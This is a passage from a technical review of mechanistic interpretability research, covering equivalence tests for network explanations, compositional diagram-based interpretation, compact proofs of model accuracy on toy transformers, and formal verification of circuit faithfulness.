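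Another response is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues worry that allowing only linear features would rule out meaningful structure, and they would rather treat each choice of features as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the features are linear. Their results lend this some support. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while a complex map was nearly perfect throughout. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Network D also shows that restricting the maps to rotations would not guarantee a unique answer.

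Researchers could use simplicity to choose between the remaining candidates, for example by comparing description lengths or by accepting only minimal circuits, which stop working if any part is removed. But Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation even for XOR, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. Sutter and colleagues likewise know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

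Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask when two explanations are equivalent instead of searching for a single correct description. They consider two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets them test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is.

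Their test, called congruity, starts by making variants of each network. It alters components that previous analysis found irrelevant to the behaviour, so each variant should keep the original's algorithm. The test then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, neither should be consistently closer. The score is

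1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s counts how often a network's own variant is at least as close, with one comparison for each network per round. If this happens half the time, s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If it happens every time, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. The formula has a weakness, because the score is also 1 if one network's variants are always closer and the other's never are.

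Sun and Toneva first tried congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. They turned the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Congruity scores were high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

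They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of supplying the right name, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If two models in a family share an algorithm, an analyst could study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger. But a high score is only statistical evidence, and the test depends on someone having already identified the irrelevant components, which is uncertain if many circuits fit equally well.

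Sun and Toneva also prove necessary and sufficient conditions that connect equivalence to the similarity of activations. Their definition can merge explanations that differ only in wording, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in network D, which fits both adding x and y first and adding y and z first. These two explanations are not equivalent, because network C implements only one of them.

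## Can a network be given a grammar and a meaning that agree?

Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm. Another approach starts from the network, divides it into parts, and requires the explanations of the parts to combine into an explanation of the whole. It relies on category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, but diagrams of boxes and wires are enough to present the main ideas.

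### Boxes and wires

In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) draw AI models as diagrams. Each wire carries values of one type, and each box takes values from its input wires and puts new ones on its output wires. An analyst can join two boxes end to end if the types of the connecting wires match, and can place any two boxes side by side. These rules act as a grammar, and a diagram built with them is the model's syntax, which records how the parts connect but not what they compute.

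A separate map F supplies the meaning, or semantics. It assigns a set of values to each wire and a function to each box, and it must preserve structure:

F(f followed by g) = F(f) followed by F(g),

with a similar rule for boxes placed side by side. The function of the whole diagram therefore follows from the functions of the boxes and the wiring, which makes the description compositional.

In the diagram of network A, one box computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and a third adds the results. In the diagram of network B, one box computes 2ReLU(x), and a wire carries x around it to a final box, which subtracts x from 2ReLU(x). F maps both diagrams to the same function, |x|. But the diagrams differ, so they can record which intermediate steps a claim about mechanism refers to.

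Some facts about a network can be proved from its wiring alone. If no path leads from an input wire to an output wire, that input cannot affect that output, whatever the boxes compute. Checking for such a path takes little computation. But ordinary neural networks have paths from nearly every input to nearly every output, so their wiring rules out very few dependencies.

Tull and colleagues also propose "rewrite explanations", which resemble derivations. Each step replaces part of a diagram with another that computes the same thing. In a toy example, Bob is in the garden, Alice is with Bob, and the question is where Alice is. One equation reduces "X is in Y; where is X?" to Y, and a few such steps reduce the whole diagram to "the garden". The explanation is only as sound as its equations. An engineer can guarantee an equation by building it into the model, but one that comes from training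 or from tests on examples may hold only approximately.

### Two routes to an explanation

A diagram explains a model only if we know what its wires and boxes stand for. Tull and colleagues use a model that predicts how slippery the floor outside a house will be. The season affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler, both affect wetness, and wetness affects slipperiness. An abstract interpretation labels the wires and boxes, for example "rain" or "average rainfall for the season". A concrete interpretation labels the values, so that 12 on the rain wire means 12 mm of rain. Rain, wetness and slipperiness are all single numbers, so they would have the same shape type. The diagram gives each its own type of wire, and the meaning of a number depends on which wire carries it.

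Gauderis and colleagues require the two kinds of interpretation to agree. Let I_S label a box by its place in the diagram, and let I_C label a function by what it does. The condition is

I_S(f) = I_C(F(f)) for every box f that has an explanation.

Labelling the box directly must give the same result as working out its function and then labelling the function. I_C is needed to check the labels against what the components compute, and I_S is needed to explain how the network does what it does.

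This condition is easy to satisfy. The label "a mathematical function" fits every box and passes. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness, which requires the explanation to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild each box's function from it:

d(F(f), R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every box f.

R turns an explanation back into a function, d measures how far apart two functions are, and ε is the tolerance. The explanation "a mathematical function" now fails, because nobody could rebuild ReLU from it.

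The commuting condition can distinguish networks A and B only if we apply it to their separate boxes. If we apply it to whole diagrams, I_S must give both networks the same explanation, because they compute the same function and I_C gives that function one explanation.

### When small errors grow

According to Gauderis and colleagues, compositional faithfulness also covers the network's overall behaviour, because rebuilding every part recovers the whole. This is true when the tolerance ε is zero, but if it is larger, later boxes can magnify the errors of earlier ones.

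Suppose box f feeds box g, and let f̂ and ĝ be the rebuilt versions, each accurate to within ε. Then for any input x,

|g(f(x)) − ĝ(f̂(x))| ≤ |g(f(x)) − g(f̂(x))| + |g(f̂(x)) − ĝ(f̂(x))| ≤ Lε + ε,

where L is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a chain of n boxes with the same L, the bound is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With ten boxes and an ε of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.1 if L is 1, but it can reach 10.23 if L is 2. For example, if every original box doubles its input and every rebuilt box doubles its input and adds 0.01, then for an input of 0 the original chain returns 0 and the rebuilt chain returns 10.23, although each rebuilt box is accurate to within 0.01.

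Palumbo and colleagues found that the share of wrong inputs can add up from step to step, but the size of an error can multiply. Errors can multiply in transformers because each layer adds its result to the residual stream. If the added part can stretch distances by a factor of K, the whole layer can stretch them by a factor of up to 1 + K.

It also matters where the analyst measures the error. The bound above compares g with ĝ at f̂(x), a value that the real network may never produce. Gauderis and colleagues allow d to cover only naturally occurring data, in which case nothing limits the error at f̂(x). The analyst can avoid this problem by bounding how far ĝ, rather than g, stretches distances, because ĝ then has to be accurate only on the network's own activations. Either way, certifying the whole network requires a proved limit on amplification as well as a tolerance for each part.

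### Compression

Many ways of dividing a network can pass these tests. Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one that leads to the shortest explanation. They start with the cost of describing the model M itself, which they call representation complexity:

L_rep(M) = L(D) + the sum of L(F(f)) over all boxes f.

L(D) is the length in bits of the description of diagram D's wiring. A compressive refinement redraws the diagram with simpler parts without changing the overall function or increasing L_rep.

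Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs:

- y₁ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄
- y₂ = 2x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄
- y₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄
- y₄ = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 4x₄

Every output depends on every input, and the layer has 16 weights. Now describe the inputs by their sums, s₁ = x₁ + x₃ and s₂ = x₂ + x₄, and their differences, t₁ = x₁ − x₃ and t₂ = x₂ − x₄. Adding and subtracting the equations gives:

- y₁ + y₃ = 4s₁ + 3s₂
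- y₂ + y₄ = 3s₁ + 6s₂
- y₁ − y₃ = 2t₁ + t₂
- y₂ − y₄ = t₁ + 2t₂

The layer is now two independent blocks with 8 weights in total. No path connects the differences to the sums, so the wiring alone proves that neither can affect the other.

Whether the new description is shorter depends on how we measure length. In one of their examples, Gauderis and colleagues count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. The table applies these figures to the four-input layer and to an eight-input layer with the same symmetry. The new diagram needs two extra boxes to convert the inputs and outputs, unless they already come as sums and differences.

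| Description | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 176 bits | 560 bits |
| Two blocks, no conversion needed | 160 bits | 352 bits |
| Two blocks, conversion boxes with no weights to list | 224 bits | 416 bits |
| Two blocks, conversion weights written out | 480 bits | 1,440 bits |

Halving the number of weights therefore shortens the description only under some codes. If a code has a standard symbol for "take sums and differences", the description using blocks is shorter for the larger layer but not for the smaller one.

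The example from Gauderis and colleagues is a linear classifier that has 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Describing it as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. A diagram in which the animal and colour outputs share a four-number bottleneck takes 1,824, and removing the wire from the bottleneck to the colour output reduces this to 1,744. Removing that wire eliminates 8 weights as well, so it shortens the description however many bits each wire and weight takes. Introducing the bottleneck saves 48 weights but adds a total of seven boxes and wires, so it would not shorten the description if each box or wire took 55 bits or more.

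The bottleneck and the animal box are both linear, so a single 2 × 32 matrix can replace them. Counted the same way, this even shorter description takes 1,136 bits. But it leaves out an intermediate step that the classifier performs, so the shortest description of a function need not describe the mechanism that computes it.

Gauderis and colleagues classify existing methods by how closely the redrawn network has to match the original:

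| Method | What must match | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Studying attention heads as they are | Everything, because nothing changes | Mechanisms that span several heads or share one |
| Transcoders, which are sparse stand-ins for single components | Each component, within ε | Regularities that span components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace influence between features | Only the whole network, within ε | Which original component does what |
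| Transformers trained to have few nonzero weights | Nothing, because they are new networks | How any existing network works |

Splitting boxes could also make the wiring unmanageable. In response, Gauderis and colleagues prove that any efficiently computable function splits into simple pieces with a few inputs each, and that the number of pieces doesn't grow exponentially. This is of limited help, because a network's individual additions and multiplications are already such pieces, and nobody understands a large network by reading through them.

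### The cost of interpretation

A short description can still be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a second length, L_int, for the description that translates the functions of the parts into human terms. They prove that L_rep + L_int is an upper bound on the length of the explanation, since anyone who has the wiring, the functions and the translation can produce the explanation.

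Their parsimony criterion compares a model M with a compressed version M′. The total cost does not rise if and only if

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

The new description must save at least as many bits as the translation adds. This condition follows from rearranging the totals and concerns only the upper bound, which could fall while the shortest possible explanation stays the same.

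The layer with sums and differences shows why L_int matters. If x₁ and x₃ are the sound levels at a person's left and right ears, the sum measures loudness and the difference gives a clue to where the sound comes from. The sum and difference are easier to interpret than the original inputs. But if x₁ is age and x₃ is salary, their sum means nothing to most people. The weights and the reduction in L_rep are the same in both cases.

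Nobody has a way to measure L_int, which Gauderis and colleagues describe as subjective. They prove that compression always meets the criterion if the code ranks models by how easy they are to interpret. But checking that a code does this requires already knowing which models are easier to interpret. For the animal classifier, they state without measurement that removing the wire does not make the classifier harder to interpret.

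The lack of experiments is a serious weakness. The classifier is a calculation on paper, not a study of a trained network. Gauderis and colleagues leave describing and validating the parts to later work, and they note that automatic compression would need efficient measures of faithfulness and complexity. Tull and colleagues likewise leave open how a model could learn a useful diagram from data.

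### Compositional behaviour without a grammar

A network can behave as if it followed a grammar without parts that correspond to that grammar. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, calls a model syntactically compositional if it explicitly breaks its input into parts and combines their functions. A model is semantically compositional if its outputs match what such a procedure would produce, even if nobody can find the parts, so an ordinary neural network could qualify. This matters for certificates because a researcher can run and inspect a fragment of the computation only if the syntax is explicit.

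To test behaviour, Duneau trains a model on one set of texts and tests it on a second set that uses the same words and rules, such as longer stories, new combinations or sentences with synonyms. A model is ε-compositional if its accuracy falls by no more than ε on the second set. The result is evidence from a sample and depends on choosing a sensible grammar. If every complete story counts as a single word, any function is compositional, so the test is meaningless.

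Duneau trained and tested models on short stories about people who move between rooms and pick things up, with questions such as "Is Andrew in the park?" The models had an explicit grammar, in which each word had its own small neural network or simulated quantum circuit and the structure of the text determined how these connected. The models answered 90–97% of the training questions correctly, but only 70–80% when the stories were longer or used synonyms. On new combinations, one type of neural model did no better than guessing, so the explicit grammar did not ensure that the models learned the intended rule.

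Duneau found out what had gone wrong by taking one of the quantum models apart and comparing fragments, such as Andrew moving to the park and another person moving there. The model did not distinguish well between people, or between recent and earlier moves. It had learned to answer a question closer to "Is somebody in the park?" Accuracy was lower on longer stories because they mention more people in the relevant place. The boxes had clear English labels, but anyone who relied on them would have misunderstood the model.

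### Checking the labels

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that labels make such diagrams look more interpretable than they are. His example is almost the same as the slippery-floor one. The mathematics would not change if the labels instead described how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. It also would not change if every label were a random string. Wentworth concludes that checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees is as hard as checking whether a neuron does.

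One commenter objected that size matters, since a model with 5 parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000. This is a good reason to prefer small models, but they are easier to interpret mainly because they have fewer labels to check.

The commuting condition cannot detect a wrong label either. Let π be a rule that consistently renames the human terms, for example by exchanging "rain" and "sprinkler" everywhere. If I_S(f) = I_C(F(f)), then

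π(I_S(f)) = π(I_C(F(f))),

so the exchanged labels also satisfy the condition. They pass the test of compositional faithfulness too, because R can undo the renaming before it rebuilds the functions. A machine could check every equation in the explanation and accept both versions.

Tull and colleagues accept that structure "underlies, but doesn't imply, interpretability", and treat the interpretation as extra information that someone must supply. They also separate claims about a model from claims about the world. In one of their examples, a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they had earned £5,000 more and had two pets. The bank's statement may be true of its model, with every label correct, but getting two pets would not make the applicant more likely to repay.

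Researchers can test labels by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria from earlier work for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- A simple classifier can read the property from the activations.
- Removing that information makes the network worse at a task that depends on the property.
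- Patching the information into a run on another input makes the network more likely to treat that input as having the property.

All of these tests need inputs that people have labeled as having the property or not. The labeled set could also serve as a declared domain. For example, one could run the network on every image in a fixed collection to prove that a neuron is active on exactly the images people marked as containing a tree, but the proof would not cover images outside the collection.

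### Explanatory optimism

Even without a proof, we may have reason to expect human labels to fit. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that a network performs well by using regularities in its task, and that people's concepts often describe the same regularities. If so, compression should tend to uncover parts that people can recognise.

This hope depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within "some explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could not understand even with good explanations but which affect the networks' behaviour.

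The transformer that adds with Fourier transforms offers some support, since researchers understood its method once they found it. However, it is a single small network, and its task already had a mathematical description. Tull and colleagues report the opposing view that networks do not automatically learn human concepts. Training rewards performance on a task, and some common techniques even discourage a network from storing a concept in a single neuron.

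Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they give no arguments for the principle. They don't define the complexity class or how to measure "most" of a network's behaviour, so nobody can yet prove or refute the conjecture. They hope for a result similar to the theorem that some computers can simulate any other computer, but a person could simulate a network by working through its arithmetic by hand and still not understand why it gives its answers. They also point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original file.

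Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their theorems assume the principle. They argue that if a network has no simpler interpretation, compression under a suitable code will fail and reveal this. But a failed search may have missed a better diagram. Even a proof of the strong principle would show only that people could understand what matters in the network, not that "rain", "tree" or any other particular label was correct.

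## Does understanding a model make proofs about it shorter?

Gauderis and colleagues prefer short explanations, but they have no way to measure how hard an explanation is to understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) judges an explanation by the proofs it makes possible. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is usually right without running it on every input.

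Their proofs have two parts. One is a computation C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a general argument, written once for all networks of the same design, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy:

accuracy(M) ≥ C(M) for every network M.

A proof about a particular network consists of the general argument plus a record of every step of running C on the network's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

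Two proofs about a network's accuracy are always available. One shows that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation and is useless. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running a perfect network on half the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation has to improve on this tradeoff by allowing a proof of a higher bound with the same computation, or of the same bound with less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of the bound as a measure of the explanation's accuracy, and the amount of computation as a measure of its simplicity.

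A proof's length measures only the work needed to check it. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross says that this measure excludes the time researchers spend studying the network.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues chose a very simple task, returning the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each number is one token, and there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They used a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and the average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

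They worked out the mechanism on one copy and then confirmed it on the others. The head gives more attention to larger tokens and copies whatever it attends to. Each step up in token size raises the attention score by about 1.24. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so a token gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the token one below it. If the two largest tokens are 31 and 30, then 31 gets about 77% of their combined weight. If they are 31 and 28, then 31 gets about 98%.

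The order of the tokens hardly matters. The last token also affects the output directly through the residual stream, but only slightly. Copying is unreliable for tokens below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such tokens.

### Replacing enumeration with understanding

The brute-force proof ignores the mechanism and runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

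The next proof is called cubic because its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It relies on the way attention combines tokens. Take the input (5, 12, 40, 20), where the right answer is 40, and pick any wrong answer. Let vᵢ be how strongly token i favours the wrong answer over the right one, including the direct effect of the last token, and let aᵢ be its attention score. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the wrong answer wins only if

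Σ vᵢ exp(aᵢ) > 0.

Each token contributes one term to this sum. If we replace both 5 and 12 with whichever has the larger term, the sum can't fall. So if the network is right on (5, 5, 40, 20) and (12, 12, 40, 20), it must also be right on (5, 12, 40, 20), and the proof doesn't need to check that input.

Suppose the largest token is 40, the last is 20, and the other two are both smaller than 40. The proof makes 40 checks, one for each smaller token, using that token as both of the other two. If 38 checks succeed, the network is right on every such input whose other two tokens are both among those 38. The single 40 can be in any of three positions, so this certifies 3 × 38² = 4,332 inputs. There are 87,360 combinations of largest, last and third token, each with a few possible numbers of copies. For each combination, the proof assumes the least favourable order. The whole proof takes about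 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an average accuracy of 95.3%.

To go below cubic cost, the proof can no longer examine each third token separately for every largest and last token. Gross and colleagues use the fact that attention falls off quickly with token size. In the network they studied most closely, the largest token usually favours the right answer by at least 7 units. A smaller token can favour a wrong answer by about 43, but it gets less attention:

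- One step below the largest token, its effect is about 43/3.4 ≈ 13 relative to the largest token, which is enough to cause an error.
- Three steps below, it is about 1.1.
- Four steps below, it is about 0.3.

Any token several steps down therefore has little effect. The proof treats all tokens further down than a chosen gap as a single case and assumes that they favour the wrong answer as strongly as any of them could. It counts inputs with a competing token closer than that as errors, which make up about 6.9% of inputs in this network.

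The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How attention combines tokens, and that order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention rises with token size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | The same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

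The last row shows how much a small piece of knowledge can help. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but we can examine only two variables at a time. We could minimise f and g separately and add the results. If f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 10, this gives 0 − 10 = −10 because it uses a different y in each part, even though the sum is always 0. If we know that f depends mainly on y, we can instead average f over x, add that average to g, and minimise only the small remainder of f separately. In this example, that gives the exact answer, 0. This method gives a valid lower bound even if f does not depend mainly on y, but the bound may then be loose.

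The savings in computation are much greater for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof certifies 88.4% accuracy on average in under two minutes. This is the best evidence that understanding can make a proof shorter, because a brute-force proof is infeasible at this length.

### Assuming the worst

When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention score to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof still has to account for this part, even though an experimenter could reasonably conclude that it is irrelevant, because a small effect could change the model's answer on some inputs.

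Wherever the explanation doesn't determine a value, the proof assumes the worst allowed value, a method Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". Gross told AXRP that, by this standard, explaining how a person grows would include showing that nothing in the body acts like a poison. Researchers usually study the behaviour a network has, and spend much less time on why it doesn't behave differently.

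The assumed damage can be far greater than the real damage. This network computes attention scores by multiplying four matrices, two that encode tokens and two that belong to the attention head. One pattern, in which scores rise with token size, accounts for nearly all of the resulting 64-by-64 table and is about 620 times as strong as the next. If the proof handles the main patterns exactly, it only has to bound the rest of the four matrices, which looks like random noise.

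In the network they studied most closely, multiplying the four remainder matrices gives a table in which two scores in the same row never differ by more than 1.85. A one-step difference in token size changes a score by about 7, so the noise is harmless. But the proofs that use the least computation can't include this multiplication, so they must bound the product using facts about each matrix.

One such fact is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For the four remainders these factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product is about 30. Allowing for the difference between two scores multiplies this by √2, which gives a bound of 43. The true value could be that large only if each matrix sent vectors in the direction that the next one stretches most. These matrices don't do that, but proving it would take a lot of computation.

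| Method | Largest possible error | Equivalent steps in token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and inspect every entry | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them, then find the largest stretch | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the largest stretch of each, then multiply | 43 | 6 |
| Add up the squared entries of each, take square roots, then multiply | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is useless because the tokens span only 63 steps. Gross and colleagues found better shortcuts. One multiplies some of the matrices and limits the error to 5.67. Another takes time proportional to the number of weights, but it only limits the error to 97, or about 14 steps. Across the 151 networks, proofs that use the slower kind of shortcut for attention certify 67.5% accuracy on average, and those that use the faster kind certify 31.6%.

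They call this problem compounding structureless noise and suspect it often has no short solution that people could understand. However, the leftovers are not completely random. Replacing their entries with random numbers of similar size gave an error of about 1.31, well below the real network's 1.85.

Gross says that multiplying the matrices together is feasible even in large networks if nothing comes between them. If there are nonlinear functions in between, a proof also has to consider how each one responds to different inputs, which can take almost as much computation as running the network on every input.

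### Modular addition

The network that finds the largest number has no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) next examined transformers that do have one, trained on modular addition with the numbers from 0 to 58. Like the network that adds with Fourier transforms, these represent each number as an angle, so adding numbers becomes adding angles. When such a network averages the representations of a and b, it gets half the angle it needs, and its MLP then doubles that angle. Earlier researchers showed this by running the MLP on every pair of inputs, but they did not explain how it doubles an angle.

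Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. For a frequency k, which sets how much of a turn each number is worth, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle of φ. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. A neuron computes the function at one value of φ, and its weights determine the width of a rectangle with that height. Adding the neurons' outputs adds the areas of the rectangles, as in the usual way of estimating the area under a curve. The weights match this account closely. For each neuron's main frequency, the shift in its output angle is almost exactly twice the shift in its input angle.

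This makes a shorter proof possible. The function changes at a rate of at most 2, so it can't move far from the height of a rectangle within that rectangle's width. Adding up these limits bounds the total error without running the layer on all 59² = 3,481 pairs. The computation for this step grows with the number of neurons plus 59, rather than the number of neurons times the number of pairs.

Yip and colleagues count a bound as meaningful if it guarantees an error smaller than the average size of the integral, which is a low bar. The bound also covers only the MLP's output, not how often the whole network is right. Gross, who worked on the study, told AXRP that the bounds are "kind of bad". The researchers know where the network places its rectangles, but not why its overestimates and underestimates cancel so well, so the proof has to assume that the errors add up rather than cancel.

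### Combining permutations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of how a type of neural network works. The networks receive two permutations and must output the result of performing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier research teams had studied such networks and disagreed about which algorithm they use.

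According to Wu and colleagues, both had missed some of the structure. They found that for permutations x and y and a candidate answer z, the network's score for z depends approximately on a single combination, x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is correct. An ideal network, whose scores depend exactly on this combination, gives 1,728,000 scores (120 for each of 14,400 inputs), but only 120 of them are different. To prove that the ideal network is right, we only need to show that the score for "leave everything in place" is higher than the other 119.

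Real networks have the symmetry only approximately, so the proof uses the explanation to build an ideal network. It then calculates the right answer's lead over the others in that network and bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. An input counts as correct only if the difference is too small to change the answer.

The program that does this is sound whatever explanation it receives, so a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false. Gross argues that proofs would therefore also be a good way to grade explanations written by AI systems, because a plausible but empty explanation would not produce a good bound.

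The new explanation gave proofs that were three times faster than brute force and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation. This is good evidence that the new explanation captures more of the mechanism, though somebody else might find a better proof based on the earlier ones. For the other 55%, the bound could be below 95% because the explanation fits poorly or because the proof bounds the error terms too loosely.

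### From hand-written proofs to language models

In all three studies, people had to work out the proof for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a replacement network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The proof first calculates how well the model would perform if the crosscoder were perfect, then bounds the error layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and add some of its own. Some of the added error arises because features interact inside the layer, so a proof that handles each feature separately needs an extra term for these interactions.

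The method can be applied to any model with a crosscoder, but current crosscoders leave too much error. Even for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the bound is meaningful within an MLP layer but not for the whole model. On average, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raises this share to 80%, but also increases reconstruction error by about 20%. The higher share should reduce the interaction terms, but the penalty doesn't stop errors from growing between layers.

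### Does length measure understanding?

Gross told AXRP that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way to measure explanations because proofs were hard to get. Gross and colleagues tested the measure by counting how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof leaves about 2³⁰, the cubic proof 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proofs 2¹² to 2¹³, so the shorter proofs use more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs that keep only the main attention pattern, the bound tends to be better in networks where that pattern is more dominant.

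But across all the proofs, those that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues say this is because a shorter description usually loses more detail. Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. A single score for understanding would have to weigh length against accuracy, and they don't propose one.

A proof can also become much shorter with very little understanding of the model. Gross says that the cubic proof needs only the insight that the network finds the answer by attending to one token, not that this token is the largest. None of the proofs used the observation that attention rises almost linearly with token size. A person would consider this an important part of the explanation, but it doesn't make these proofs shorter.

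This measure leaves out the computation needed to find some of the information a proof uses. For example, the sub-cubic proof needs a table of how far below the largest token the others must be. Computing the table in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only storing and checking the table counts. That is reasonable for a certificate, but it means that a short proof may depend on a long search from which nobody learned anything.

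Gross also told AXRP that "essentially all" of the length in these studies comes from error terms. For permutations, proving that the ideal network works takes very little work, and nearly all the effort goes into showing that the real network resembles it. Proof length therefore mostly measures how hard it is to connect an explanation to a particular set of weights. That difficulty matters for certification, but it is separate from how well people understand the algorithm.

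The theorems are only about accuracy, so they could not distinguish networks A and B. Evidence about the mechanism comes from the steps of the proof, and two different explanations might lead to equally short proofs. A bound of 95% leaves up to 5% of inputs uncertified, and a dangerous failure could occur on one of them. The proofs can give more weight to particular inputs, but Gross warns that the bounds might then be much worse.

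These proofs are not fully machine-checked either. The general arguments are written on paper, although Gross says researchers could write them in a proof assistant. Gross and colleagues leave the gap between real and rounded numbers to future work, but they describe what a proof would need to close it.

Gross says that if compact proofs were the only standard, current interpretability would look "horrible", because it rarely does much better than brute force. He thinks the field is doing better at discovering how networks can perform a task. For deployed language models, he expects only simple savings, such as treating two capitalisations of a word as one case. He sees more hope in retraining a model to match a partial explanation before proving anything about it, or in replacing worst-case bounds on the noise with estimates of its typical effect.

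## Can a circuit be proved faithful to its network?

A compact proof bounds how often a whole network is right, whereas researchers who propose a circuit claim that a small part of the network is enough to produce a behaviour. They usually test this claim by patching the rest of the network on a sample of inputs.

An unfaithful circuit can pass a test because of the inputs sampled or the values patched in. Network A computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a proposed circuit keeps only ReLU(x), with the other unit set to 0. The circuit and the network agree on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, but on −3 the network returns 3 and the circuit returns 0. If the other unit is instead set to its value on −3, the circuit returns 3 + 3 = 6 on the input 3, so even the agreement on 3 depended on choosing 0.

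A few more samples would have exposed these errors, but sampling cannot show that something never happens across a continuous range of inputs. Many safety claims have this form, for example that a model cannot produce a forbidden word unless a particular feature is active.

### Running the circuit beside the network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a neural-network verifier to prove two kinds of faithfulness. Let f_G be the network, and let f_C(z | α) be the circuit's output on input z when the components outside the circuit have the values α. The tolerance δ is the largest difference allowed between the network's output and the circuit's.

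- Input robustness: |f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a range Z, with α fixed.
- Patching robustness: |f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for each chosen input x, and for every α that the network produces on some input in Z.

For the circuit in network A, with the other unit at 0, input robustness holds with δ = 0 if Z runs from 0 to 1. If Z runs from −1 to 1, it holds only if δ is at least 1.

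A verifier normally analyses one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into a single larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. Bounding each output separately would give a much weaker result. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, network A and its circuit both return numbers from 0 to 1. Those ranges alone would allow a difference of 1, although the two outputs are always equal.

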